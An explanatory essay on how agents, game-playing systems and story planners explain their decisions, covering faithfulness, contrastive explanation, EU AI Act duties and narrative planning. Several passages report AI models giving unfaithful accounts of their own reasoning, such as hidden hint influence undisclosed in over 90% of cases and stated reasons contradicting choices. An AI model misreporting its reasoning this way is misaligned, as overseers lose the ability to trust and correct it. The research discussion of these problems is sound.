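# How storytelling and commonsense reasoning agents explain their decisions to people

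## What it means for an agent to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how AI systems can explain what they do in a way people understand. One branch deals with agents, systems that choose actions one after another to reach a goal, such as a program that plans the plot of a story or one that plays a text adventure game. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in such explanations back at least to MYCIN, a rule-based program for medical diagnosis, and the other expert systems of its era. Neural networks have made the problem harder because even specialists struggle to interpret them.

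An explanation can fail because it sounds right but has little to do with how the system reached its decision. It can also fail because it describes the decision accurately but doesn't help the listener understand it.

Riedl, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, counts a system as an agent if it can make some decisions on its own, given a goal. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A learned agent gets its policy through training, which adjusts a neural network until its choices earn more reward, so nobody writes the rule down. The policy is then a function π(o) → a, which maps an observation o to an action a.

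Commonsense knowledge is the everyday facts and expectations that people leave unsaid. Some of it is declarative (a locked door needs a key) and some is procedural (a waiter does not bring the bill until somebody asks). Riedl gives the example of a robot that lacks this knowledge. A sick person asks it to fetch a prescription from the pharmacy as fast as possible, so it walks behind the counter, takes the drug and goes home. The robot did what the person asked, but it stole the drug because the person never mentioned paying, which a human would have known to do.

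### The lamp in Zork

Most methods for explaining AI systems were developed for single predictions. A classifier computes one output from one input, y = f(x), and an explanation attributes that output to parts of the input, such as particular pixels or words. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an agent's run, written as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes and o_t is what it then observes. Success or failure depends on the whole sequence, and the reason for any one action often does too.

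Zork, a 1977 text adventure from MIT, shows the difficulty. The player reads descriptions of places, types commands in reply, and scores points by collecting treasures and putting them in a trophy case. Early on, the player can pick up a lamp, which earns no points. Much later, the player has to go through an unlit cellar, where a monster called a grue eats anyone without a light.

Suppose someone watching an agent play a game asks why it took the lamp, when nothing in the room explains the choice. If the agent learned its policy from practice games, an accurate reply would be that, over many trials, taking the lamp in situations like this one gave the best chance of future reward. Riedl uses nearly the same sentence as an example of an explanation that leaves people unsatisfied. They want to hear that the agent will need the lamp in the cellar, which is still far off when it picks the lamp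 up.

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) distinguishes immediate explanations from temporally extended ones. An immediate explanation names the facts that most influenced the agent's current step, while a temporally extended one identifies the few steps in a whole run that the outcome depended on. For example, an immediate explanation can report that there is a lamp in the room, but explaining how the lamp helped the agent reach the cellar requires a temporally extended one.

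*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) represents the game's dependencies as a directed graph without loops. Each node is either a reward to collect or a requirement to meet, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first supplies an item or location that the second needs. The paper then sorts the nodes into levels so that no node depends on another on the same level. A bottleneck is a node that is alone on its level and has a reward beyond it, so every route to that reward passes through it. The cellar is one bottleneck, and another is a flooded room that the player can enter only after visiting the reservoir controls to drain it. In both cases, the game gives no reward for the preparatory step. Storytelling researchers would call having a light a precondition of crossing the cellar, meaning a fact that must hold before the event can happen.

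Chaduvula and colleagues compared ways of explaining a plain classification task with ways of explaining language-model agents, which people now use for ordinary work. On the classification task, methods that score input features gave stable rankings (a rank correlation of 0.86). On two benchmarks of tool-using agents, the same methods could show which general kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. Reading the execution trace, the log of the agent's actions, tool calls and results, worked better for this. A language model acting as judge marked each trace for violations without access to the outcomes. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. These are associations, and the judge can also err.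 *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes a point consistent with these results, that a small error early in a plan can spread through every task that depends on it.

An agent can give a sensible reason for a move that later ruins its game. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had several chatbots play Zork and read the reasoning they wrote before each move. In a maze, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed dropping items to mark its path, which is a reasonable way to navigate one. In one game it dropped its lantern, and it later walked into a dark area without it. Gerrits ran each setting only five times, chose examples for illustration without counting how common they were, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the example is little evidence of how often this happens now.

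### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the definitions that later work relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. The paper's example is a model attached to a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator will produce sentences like those people write, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's computation.

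An explanation can be faithful or convincing even when the decision is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can reach a wrong answer and faithfully report the bad reasoning behind it. Such a report is still useful because it gives the user a chance to spot the mistake. A convincing account of reasoning that never took place is worse. The same paper cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

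Telling these cases apart is hard because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next. One proxy is whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the system will do in other cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every main model tested improved predictions of that model's behaviour, and explanations from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The predictors were also models, so people might benefit less. Some explanations were still badly misleading. In a driving dilemma, one model's choice contradicted its stated reasons after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

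Explanations also differ in where they come from. Designers can build a model so that people can read its workings, or they can leave the model alone and use a post-hoc method, which produces the explanation after the decision. Sado and colleagues note that a post-hoc method need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. A post-hoc explanation can still be faithful. For example, a list of actions that somebody compiles from an agent's log can be exactly right. The game-playing agent of Peng and colleagues uses both approaches. It represents the world as a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the form subject, relation, object, which people can read as it plays. Its account of the whole run comes from an analysis after the game.

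A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Chaduvula and colleagues treat it as a self-report that can differ from whatever drove the action, even though it comes before the decision and so looks built-in. They recommend checking each stated intention against the corresponding log entry.

Riedl observes that people cannot report on their neurons when asked why they did something, so they give a rationale, which is a reason that makes the action make sense and is consistent with what they know of themselves. Listeners accept it as a rationale. A machine can also offer rationales, in the words a person in its place might have used, that are not presented as accounts of how it works. The danger is that listeners take them as such accounts anyway.

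### Why this and not that

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He most emphasizes that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask "why P?" nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what they had expected. His example is the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

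The right explanation for taking the lamp also depends on the question. The dark cellar explains why the agent took the lamp rather than left it, but not why it took the lamp then rather than coming back for it. For the second question, the useful fact is that the trap door crashes shut behind the player and someone bars it, as one of Gerrits's game logs shows.

Contrast makes the explainer's job easier in one respect. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it is enough to mention that the animal has eight legs where a beetle has six; eyes and wings can stay out of it. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper from the same year, makes the general point that an answer can be complete in this sense even if nobody knows all the causes. The trouble is that people usually leave the foil unspoken. Treating the question as "why P rather than not P?" is no way out,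 Miller reports, because answering that means listing every cause of P. The system has to ask for the foil or guess it, perhaps from what would have been normal in the situation. (Not everyone he surveys agrees that a foil is always there. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity, and then want the causal story without gaps.)

If a developer records only what an agent did, no one can answer the question "Why did you not do Q?" Chaduvula and colleagues therefore want an explanation of a step to come with the actions and tools available to the agent at the time.

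Miller's other main finding here is that people select one or two causes from a possibly endless number and call those the explanation. Printing the causal chain is therefore, in his terms, attribution, because the listener still has to do the explaining. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) make a similar complaint about ChatGPT's agent mode, which displays so many step-by-step actions that users cannot review them all. Miller also reports that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, which may be what is wrong with the reply about the lamp and the chance of future reward.

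An agent could still mislead people through its choice of causes, even if every cause it named really contributed to its decision. Miller allows that when the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better. This is hard to reconcile with *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Miller concedes that the explainer's goal here differs from the listener's. A listener who wanted to understand the decision is instead persuaded to trust the agent, which seems reason enough not to allow such explanations in any system that people must check. Miller's evidence also concerns people explaining things to each other. Because people tend to treat machines as somewhat human, it is reasonable to expect that they will want the same from a machine, but this needs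 separate tests.

### Explanations told as stories

If people want a few connected causes that lead from something they expected to something that surprised them, a story seems a natural form for an explanation. Riedl (2016) proposed this form in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, arguing that any process or procedure can be told as a narrative, a connected sequence of events and their causes. An AI system can therefore explain in a narrative how it reached a conclusion or why it acted, including what would have happened had things been different. Riedl hypothesized that non-experts will follow such explanations more easily because the human mind is tuned to stories.

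It is easy to accept that any procedure can be told as a narrative, but a narrative can also describe a procedure that never happened, so the form doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The claim that non-experts will understand a narrative better is empirical, and Riedl's position paper offers no experiment to support it. Testing it requires trials with people, and asking them which explanation they like is not enough. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal which found that the explanations users considered good were not the ones that helped them.

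Stories also require commonsense knowledge, because people leave out whatever their audience can supply. In Riedl's example, a newspaper report of a bank robbery contains what set that robbery apart from others, so a system that learned from such reports would never find out what all bank robberies have in common. The system must already have that knowledge to understand a report or to write one that makes sense. To write one, it must also keep track of causes over long stretches, since an event near the end may depend on something that happened near the beginning, as crossing the cellar depends on the lamp.

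Stories can be short because listeners fill in what is missing. "The player took the lamp and later went down to the cellar" leaves out that cellars are dark, that lamps give light, and that the player took the lamp with the cellar in mind. Most readers will add all three without noticing. The first two are safe to assume, but the third is a motive, which readers infer from their experience of other people. Riedl warns that this experience is a poor guide to systems that solve problems in their own way. A policy that learned only that games with the lamp end in higher scores may not have represented the cellar at all when it took the lamp.

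## Deciding what must be explained, to whom, and what safety requires

Anyone who wants an agent to explain itself has to decide early which questions it must be able to answer, because the answers depend on records the agent makes while it works.

### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, identified those questions for agents that act over long periods. They define explainable agency as an autonomous agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that led to them. They consider an agent that receives instructions, carries them out with little or no contact, and answers questions afterwards, like a military robot that reports to its supervisor after a mission. Two earlier military systems, from 1994 and 2004, already recorded their decisions and could answer what-if questions, but they mainly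 reacted to events using stored knowledge and did not generate plans that would need explaining.

A household example shows what the requirements involve. Suppose a care agency places a robot in an elderly woman's flat, and one of its jobs is to carry her tablets from the bathroom to the living room at eight every evening. It plans to go through the hall. One evening a laundry basket blocks the hall, so the robot goes through the kitchen instead, where it knocks a kettle off the counter and scalds a visitor. Langley and colleagues would require four abilities of this robot:

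- It must explain the choices it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred the one it chose. Here it would say that it had compared the hall with the kitchen and picked the hall because it was shorter.
- It must report what it did, in as much detail as the listener needs, and connect its actions to its goals and plans.
- It must say where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request, it should also say what would have been better in hindsight, such as waiting for somebody to move the basket.
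- It must put all this in terms people use, such as beliefs, goals and activities, even if it stores the information in some other form.

The agent needs a memory of its decisions to explain them. Langley and colleagues want it to store the states, actions and values it considered while planning, its reasons for preferring some options, a record of what it then did, and any anomaly that made it revise the plan. They compare these memories to the think-aloud protocols that the psychologists Newell and Simon collected from people solving problems, but the agent keeps its memories so that it can answer questions later.

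The record of alternatives can reveal faults that a list of actions would miss. Riedl's robot, which took the medicine from the pharmacy without paying, could accurately report everything it did. A list of the options it had considered would show that paying was never among them. That would point to missing commonsense knowledge, which needs a different repair from a bad choice between known options.

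Langley and colleagues assume that the agent plans by searching through possible courses of action, and such a planner already has the alternatives available. A learned policy may produce only a score for each action. Its developers can log the scores, but a low score for the kitchen route doesn't explain what is wrong with that route. In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities, and they thought the shift to statistical learning had made explanation harder.

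An agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so they also suggest asking people how clear and suitable its answers are and how much they trust it. They suggest a more objective measure too, which is whether people can predict what the agent will do in new situations. Trust seems the weakest of these measures, because a persuasive answer can increase trust even when it is false.

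### Who is asking

At least four people have questions about the kettle. The resident wants to know why the robot came through the kitchen. A supervisor at the care agency, who can watch the robot remotely and stop it, must decide while it is moving whether to let it continue. An incident investigator who arrives days later wants to know how the visitor was scalded. A regulator cares less about that evening than about whether people can stop every robot of this model and find out afterwards what it did.

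One way to decide what explanation each person needs is to ask what they will do with it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in courses. Their catalogue links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Some actions take place inside the system, such as opening a patient's record, some take place outside it, such as phoning the pharmacist, and the rest are changes in what the person thinks. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the variables the model used, could think only of trusting the application more.

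The participants saw a mock-up that did not respond to clicks, so the catalogue records only what people said they would do. It still suggests checking each requirement by asking what the person receiving the information could decide or do with it. After hearing about the basket, the resident can move it, while the supervisor can stop the robot, the investigator can recommend a repair, and the regulator can take the model off the market. If nobody can name a decision or action that depends on the information, it probably doesn't belong in that person's explanation.

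The explanation a supervisor needs is hard to design because it has to arrive in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents do little to help the people who oversee them. The steps come too fast to review, and people who have to approve one after another stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails.

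This is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence concerns chatbots and coding agents, so the effects may differ for someone who supervises robots. Still, it is reasonable to conclude from it that a supervisor should get few alerts, each with enough information to make a decision.

### Why explaining single outputs is too little

The investigator needs to reconstruct a whole sequence of events. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2026 that explanations of single components are not enough to do this for agents that plan over many steps and use tools. In their example, someone diagnosing a failure has a map of the pixels that mattered to the vision component, the attention weights of a language model and a log of tool calls. These measure different things, and there is no obvious way to combine them to judge which part went wrong.

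Errors are also harder to explain when their effects are delayed. In their example, a perception error at step *t* limits the agent's reasoning at *t*+2, changes its choice of tool at *t*+4 and leads to a visible failure only at *t*+7. If the tablet robot's camera had mistaken a shadow for a laundry basket, an accurate explanation of how the arm moved near the kettle could still miss that cause.

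Zhu and colleagues also make a mathematical argument about SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions. SHAP divides the credit for an output among *n* inputs. It goes through all 2ⁿ subsets of the inputs and averages how much the output changes when a given input is added to a subset. This makes sense if the model can still produce a meaningful output when some inputs are missing.

An agent's components are not interchangeable in that way. Let *v*(*S*) be how well the tablet robot does its job with only the components in *S*, where the components are its camera, its planner and its arm. With all three, *v* = 1. If any one is missing, the robot delivers nothing, so *v* = 0 for each of the seven other subsets. SHAP then gives every component a credit of 1/3. It will do so for any successful delivery, so the result reveals nothing about what happened during a particular one. (The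 numbers are an illustration; Zhu and colleagues make the point in general terms.)

They report no experiments of their own, and the system-wide tools they call for have mostly not been built yet. The comparison by Chaduvula and colleagues supports the same view, since execution traces helped to locate failures that feature scores could not. Developers can keep better records now. Zhu and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of their reasoning paths, intermediate states or messages between agents. Chaduvula and colleagues add that when an agent looks information up, reliable attribution often requires provenance, a record of which source supplied what.

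### Written reasoning as evidence

Showing a language-model agent's chain of thought to the supervisor, or filing it for the investigator, is risky even though the text resembles the memory Langley and colleagues wanted. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that this text can give people unwarranted confidence in high-stakes situations because it looks like the product of a rigorous process. Ehsan and Riedl, among others, had raised the same concern in 2024. Researchers have even trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly.

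Asking a model afterwards does not reliably reveal what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning and then asked the models about the answers that changed. The models did not disclose the influence of the most extreme hints in over 90% of cases.

Developers should still keep the written reasoning, since it is part of what the system produced and may contain the first sign of a mistake. An investigator should check it against the log, as with any self-report. The greater danger may be that the supervisor, who has no time to check anything, approves a decision because the written reasoning looks careful.

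### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains several duties that bear on explanation, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class in two ways. It can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Or it can be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a conformity assessment by a third party.

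Some duties bind the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and others bind the deployer, which uses it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. The care agency would therefore be a deployer, but a family that bought the same robot for itself would not.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits its purpose. It does not mention rejected alternatives, so an agent could keep a log that satisfies the law and still be unable to explain its planning.

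Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override, reverse or disregard them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone could realistically do all this at each decision. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people.

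Article 86 comes closest to a right to ask why a decision was made. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can invoke it when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

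This duty applies to decisions that an organization made with the help of an AI system, so much of the evidence will be in the organization's own files. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organization BEUC, holds that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This is a demanding test, because someone who learns only that an algorithm weighed several factors has nothing to contest.

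The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Annex III uses | Annex I products, except machinery and others in Section B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
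| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Assigning people to oversee the system (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026, with doubts | Does not apply |

The doubts about Article 86 arise because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026, which remains in the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, still applies to it. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, so a deployer who receives a request before December 2027 could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. It is unclear whether a court would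 agree.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider can keep selling new units of an unchanged design without the new duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

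A household robot will often count as machinery, which the European Union moved to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the provider's duties on logging, information and oversight, but need not reflect the deployer's duties under Article 26.

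The robot's AI also has to qualify as high-risk. According to the Omnibus, a system intended solely for convenience or user assistance has no safety function. Stopping the arm when a person comes close would be a safety function, while scheduling the tablets might not be. The scheduling software could still qualify if its failure would endanger somebody. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly mentions calls to clarify that household appliances are outside the requirements.

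The AI Act may therefore not require the care agency's robot to keep a log before August 2028, and perhaps not after that either. Whoever builds or buys the robot has to work out the requirements from what could go wrong in the flat.

### A requirement sheet for the tablet robot

The sheet below puts those requirements in testable form. The times and thresholds are examples, and a real project would set its own after studying the hazards.

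| Who asks | Question | Evidence | Time allowed | Pass test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Why did you come through the kitchen and not the hall? | The planned route, the alternative, and the sensor reading that made the robot change its plan | 5 seconds, in one or two spoken sentences | Residents correctly predict the robot's route in 8 of 10 new situations, and every cause it gives matches a log entry |
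| Supervisor | Should I let it carry on? | The goal, the next step, what has departed from the plan, and any person or hazard on the new route | Before the risky step; the robot waits for an answer | In drills, supervisors stop 19 of 20 unsafe plans and no more than 1 in 10 safe ones |
| Investigator | What led to the injury, and where could it have gone differently? | Time-stamped sensor readings, options and their scores, changes of plan, commands, approvals, written reasoning and software versions | The robot locks the log at once; the agency hands over a copy within 24 hours | Two investigators, working separately from the log, both find the planted fault in 9 of 10 staged incidents |
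| Regulator | Can people stop every robot of this model and reconstruct what it did? | Design documents, drill results, the history of software changes, and logs from robots the regulator picks | Before sale, and within 10 working days of a request | Every log in the sample is complete, and the stop control works on every robot tested |

All four answers draw on the same log, so the resident and the investigator get consistent accounts. The resident's row contains two tests because an answer could pass one and fail the other. If the robot told her that it had come through the kitchen to check on her visitor, she might find that considerate, but the log would contain no such goal. An answer that listed every sensor reading would match the log but would not help her predict what the robot will do.

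The supervisor's row requires the robot to wait, because an explanation given after the kettle has fallen is useless for oversight. In the example, the robot would have stopped at the kitchen door and reported that the hall was blocked and that the new route passed a person and a kettle. The supervisor could have told it to stay there until somebody moved the basket. If the robot asked permission at every obstacle, people would soon start approving without looking, so the drills also count the safe plans that supervisors stop. The developers would have to limit pauses to a short list of hazards, such as hot liquids and stairs.

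A log this detailed also records the private life of the resident and her visitors, and the amended AI Act confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under it. The developers could set the robot to keep full sensor readings only from the few minutes around a collision or a change of plan. The record might then omit an error that began earlier, like the ones Zhu and colleagues describe.

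## Building a storytelling system that can say why each event happens

Langley and colleagues wanted agents to store their reasons so that the agents could answer questions later. A story planner, a program that builds a plot backwards from its ending, already has to store its reasons for including each event in order to finish the story.

### Planning backwards from an ending

A story planner needs a list of the actions possible in its world, with each action's preconditions and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014; first published in a journal in 2010) describes a world in which a knight can slay a monster only if both are alive and in the same place. Afterwards the monster is no longer alive. A human author writes this list and supplies the starting situation and the ending.

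The planner then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a fact that the ending, or an event already in the plot, requires and that nothing yet provides.
2. It finds a source for that fact, which can be the starting situation, an event already in the plot or a new event from the list.
3. It records a causal link from the source to whatever needs the fact. If the source is a new event, its preconditions now need sources too.
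4. It checks whether another event could undo the fact before it is needed, and if so it changes the order of events.

The planner stops when every precondition has a source. If it cannot continue, it goes back and tries a different choice. The finished plan is a tuple ⟨S, B, O, L⟩, where S is the set of events, B assigns a character or object to each role, O is the set of ordering constraints, and L is the set of causal links. A link s₁ →ᵖ s₂ means that event s₁ makes fact p true and that p is a precondition of event s₂.

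A program can answer "why did s₁ happen?" by following the links that lead out of s₁, and "how was s₂ possible?" by following the links that lead into s₂, so it doesn't have to compose a reason afterwards.

The answers can still be useless to a reader. In Riedl and Young's example, the author asks for a story that ends with a princess locked in a tower and a king dead. An ordinary planner might have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. If a reader asked why she killed him, the program could accurately reply that the ending requires a dead king. But the reader wants to know her motive, and the plan doesn't include one.

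### The author's reasons and the character's

Riedl and Young's planner separates the author's goals from the characters' goals. The king in the example presumably does not want to die, even though the author needs him to.

They add a fifth part to the plan, a set of frames of commitment. Each frame holds a character, a goal, and the actions the character takes to reach that goal, the last of which achieves it. An earlier event or the starting situation must give the character the goal. A plan is complete only if every action belongs to at least one frame, except for "happenings" such as accidents and forces of nature, which nobody has to intend.

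Their better version of the story has five events:

1. A princess and a knight become lovers.
2. The king asks her to marry him.
3. She turns him down.
4. He locks her in the tower.
5. The knight kills him.

Riedl and Young outline how these events depend on each other. The table lists links a planner could record, with some details added for illustration.

| From | What it provides | To |
|---|---|---|
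| Event 1 | The princess wants to turn the king down | Event 3 |
| Event 1 | The knight wants the king dead | Event 5 |
| Event 2 | There is a proposal to refuse | Event 3 |
| Event 3 | The king wants the princess locked up | Event 4 |
| Event 4 | The princess is in the tower | Ending |
| Event 5 | The king is dead | Ending |

The planner would build this story backward from the ending. It adds events 4 and 5 because the ending requires them. The king must be alive to lock anyone up, so event 4 has to come before event 5. The king's goal needs a cause, so the planner adds the refusal (event 3). The refusal requires a proposal (event 2) and a reason for the princess to refuse (event 1), so the planner adds those too. Event 1 also gives the knight his motive.

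Three "why" questions show what the links can answer.

The king locks the princess in the tower to punish her for refusing him. The author has him do it because the story ends with her in the tower.

The author has the king propose so that the princess can refuse him. The king's own reason would naturally be that he wanted to marry her, but Riedl and Young's planner could not record that, because it assumes that characters achieve every goal they act on, and this king never marries. The planner would have to give him a goal that the proposal did achieve, such as letting the princess know his wishes. Wang and Kreminski (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* that Ware and colleagues removed this restriction in 2013 by letting a plan include actions that a character intends but never carries out.

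The knight kills the king after event 4 and not before because the author needs the king alive to lock someone in a tower. Only the author has this reason. The knight's love for the princess explains why he kills the king but not why he waits.

The author's reasons are a more faithful account of how the program made its choices than the characters' reasons are. In Riedl and Young's other example, an author asks for a story in which the President of the United States becomes corrupt. The planner adds a bribe because bribery has that effect. It then looks through the bribe's other effects for something the villain might have wanted, and settles on control over the President. The villain's motive played no part in selecting the bribe, and the planner added it afterwards as a rationale. But once the planner has assigned a motive, it must find a cause for that motive, which can bring new events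 into the plot. The story about the king, for example, contains a refusal because the planner needed a cause for his wish to punish the princess.

Riedl and Young tested whether readers understood the resulting stories better. They gave their planner and a conventional one the same world, loosely based on *Aladdin*, and the same ending, in which King Jafar has married Jasmine and the genie is dead. Thirty-two computer science undergraduates each read one of the two stories, then rated possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin slew the dragon, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). Riedl and Young had already sorted the answers into good and poor using QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories.

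Readers of the new planner's story rated the good answers 3.20 on average, compared with 2.99 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.0585). They rated the poor answers 1.19, compared with 1.30 (p < 0.05). Both differences are small, and the new planner's story was also longer and stated motives outright, with sentences such as "King Jafar wants to marry Jasmine." The study may show only that people judge motives better when the text states them. However, the text could include these motives because the new planner recorded them, which the conventional planner did not do.

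The planner took about 12.3 hours to plan the Aladdin story, though it spent about 11.6 of those hours reclaiming memory. It ran out of memory without a scoring rule, written for this story, about which goals were reasonable for the characters. A person also had to write out every action in advance, and the planner could use only those actions.

### Commonsense in place of hand-written rules

*Automated Storytelling via Causal, Commonsense Plot Ordering* (Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of actions with COMET, a language model trained to make everyday inferences. COMET learned from ATOMIC, a collection of 877,000 if-then statements about what people typically want, need and feel before and after an event.

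The C2PO system takes a few plot points from the summary of an existing story and fills in the events between them. Starting from the earlier plot point, it repeatedly uses COMET to predict what the character would want to do next. Starting from the later one, it repeatedly predicts what the character would have needed to do first. This produces two branching sets of events, which C2PO joins where the connection is most probable. The score for a join is the sum of two normalized probabilities, one that the earlier event makes the character want to do the later one and the other that the later event requires the earlier one. C2PO then generates the story by taking a random walk through the resulting graph.

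Ammanabrolu and colleagues call these connections soft causal relations. In an ordinary planner, John cannot shoot Xavier unless he has a gun and they are in the same place. A soft relation records only what a reader would expect, such as that someone who wants to fight probably wants a weapon. It therefore gives a weaker answer to "why?", because it shows that one event often goes with another but not that the story needed it.

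In one sample, Sherlock Holmes notices the knees of a pair of trousers and later taps in front of a shop. Between these plot points, C2PO adds that he wants to clean up, take a shower, get ready and walk to the store. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the shower has nothing to do with the mystery.

People nevertheless preferred C2PO's stories on most measures. In the study, 351 participants each compared a C2PO mystery or fairy tale with one that another system had generated from the same plot points. They answered six questions, which covered plausible order, whether sentences made sense in context, keeping to a single plot, overall quality, enjoyment and fit with the genre. When the other system was a general language model adapted to fill gaps, participants preferred C2PO on all six. When it was a storytelling system without commonsense inferences, they preferred C2PO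 on all but enjoyment and genre, where there was no significant difference. Participants were not asked why any event had happened, so the study provides evidence about coherence but only indirect evidence about explanation.

The shower may partly result from how ATOMIC stores knowledge. *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) points out that ATOMIC describes events outside any story. For "PersonX arrives the next day", ATOMIC lists going on vacation and attending a reunion as possible intentions, and relaxing and meeting friends as possible effects. It doesn't record which effect belongs with which intention.

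GLUCOSE, their own dataset, ties every cause to a particular story. One of its stories has five sentences: Gage was riding his bike, a car turned in front of him, he turned sharply, he fell off, and he skinned his knee. For a chosen sentence, workers could record ten kinds of causal information. Five concern what came before. For Gage's sharp turn, these are:

- an event that caused or enabled it (a car turned in front of him)
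- an emotion or basic drive that motivated it (Gage wanted safety)
- a location that enabled it (he was close to a car)
- a possession that enabled it (he had a bike)
- any other enabling attribute (none here)

The other five concern what came after: another event, an emotion, or a change in location, possession or anything else. Workers also turned each statement into a general rule. "Gage wants safety" became the rule that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous. An explanation can therefore include both what happened in the story and the everyday rule that connects it to other situations.

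The dataset contains about 670,000 statements and rules drawn from 4,881 simple stories, with three workers assigned to each sentence. Pilot studies began with 18 kinds of cause, but workers could not reliably tell them all apart. They disagreed so much about whether something caused an event or enabled it that the researchers merged the two categories. This loses a distinction that matters for explanation, because owning a bike enabled Gage to turn but would be a strange answer to why he turned.

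Mostafazadeh and colleagues then tested whether language models could supply such causes for new stories. Judges rated the answers from 0 to 3. GPT-2, without training on GLUCOSE, averaged between 0.6 and 1.2 depending on the kind of cause. The best model trained on GLUCOSE scored close to human answers on many kinds of cause, though a gap remained. The test included only cases on which three workers had closely agreed, so the results are weaker evidence about events whose causes people dispute.

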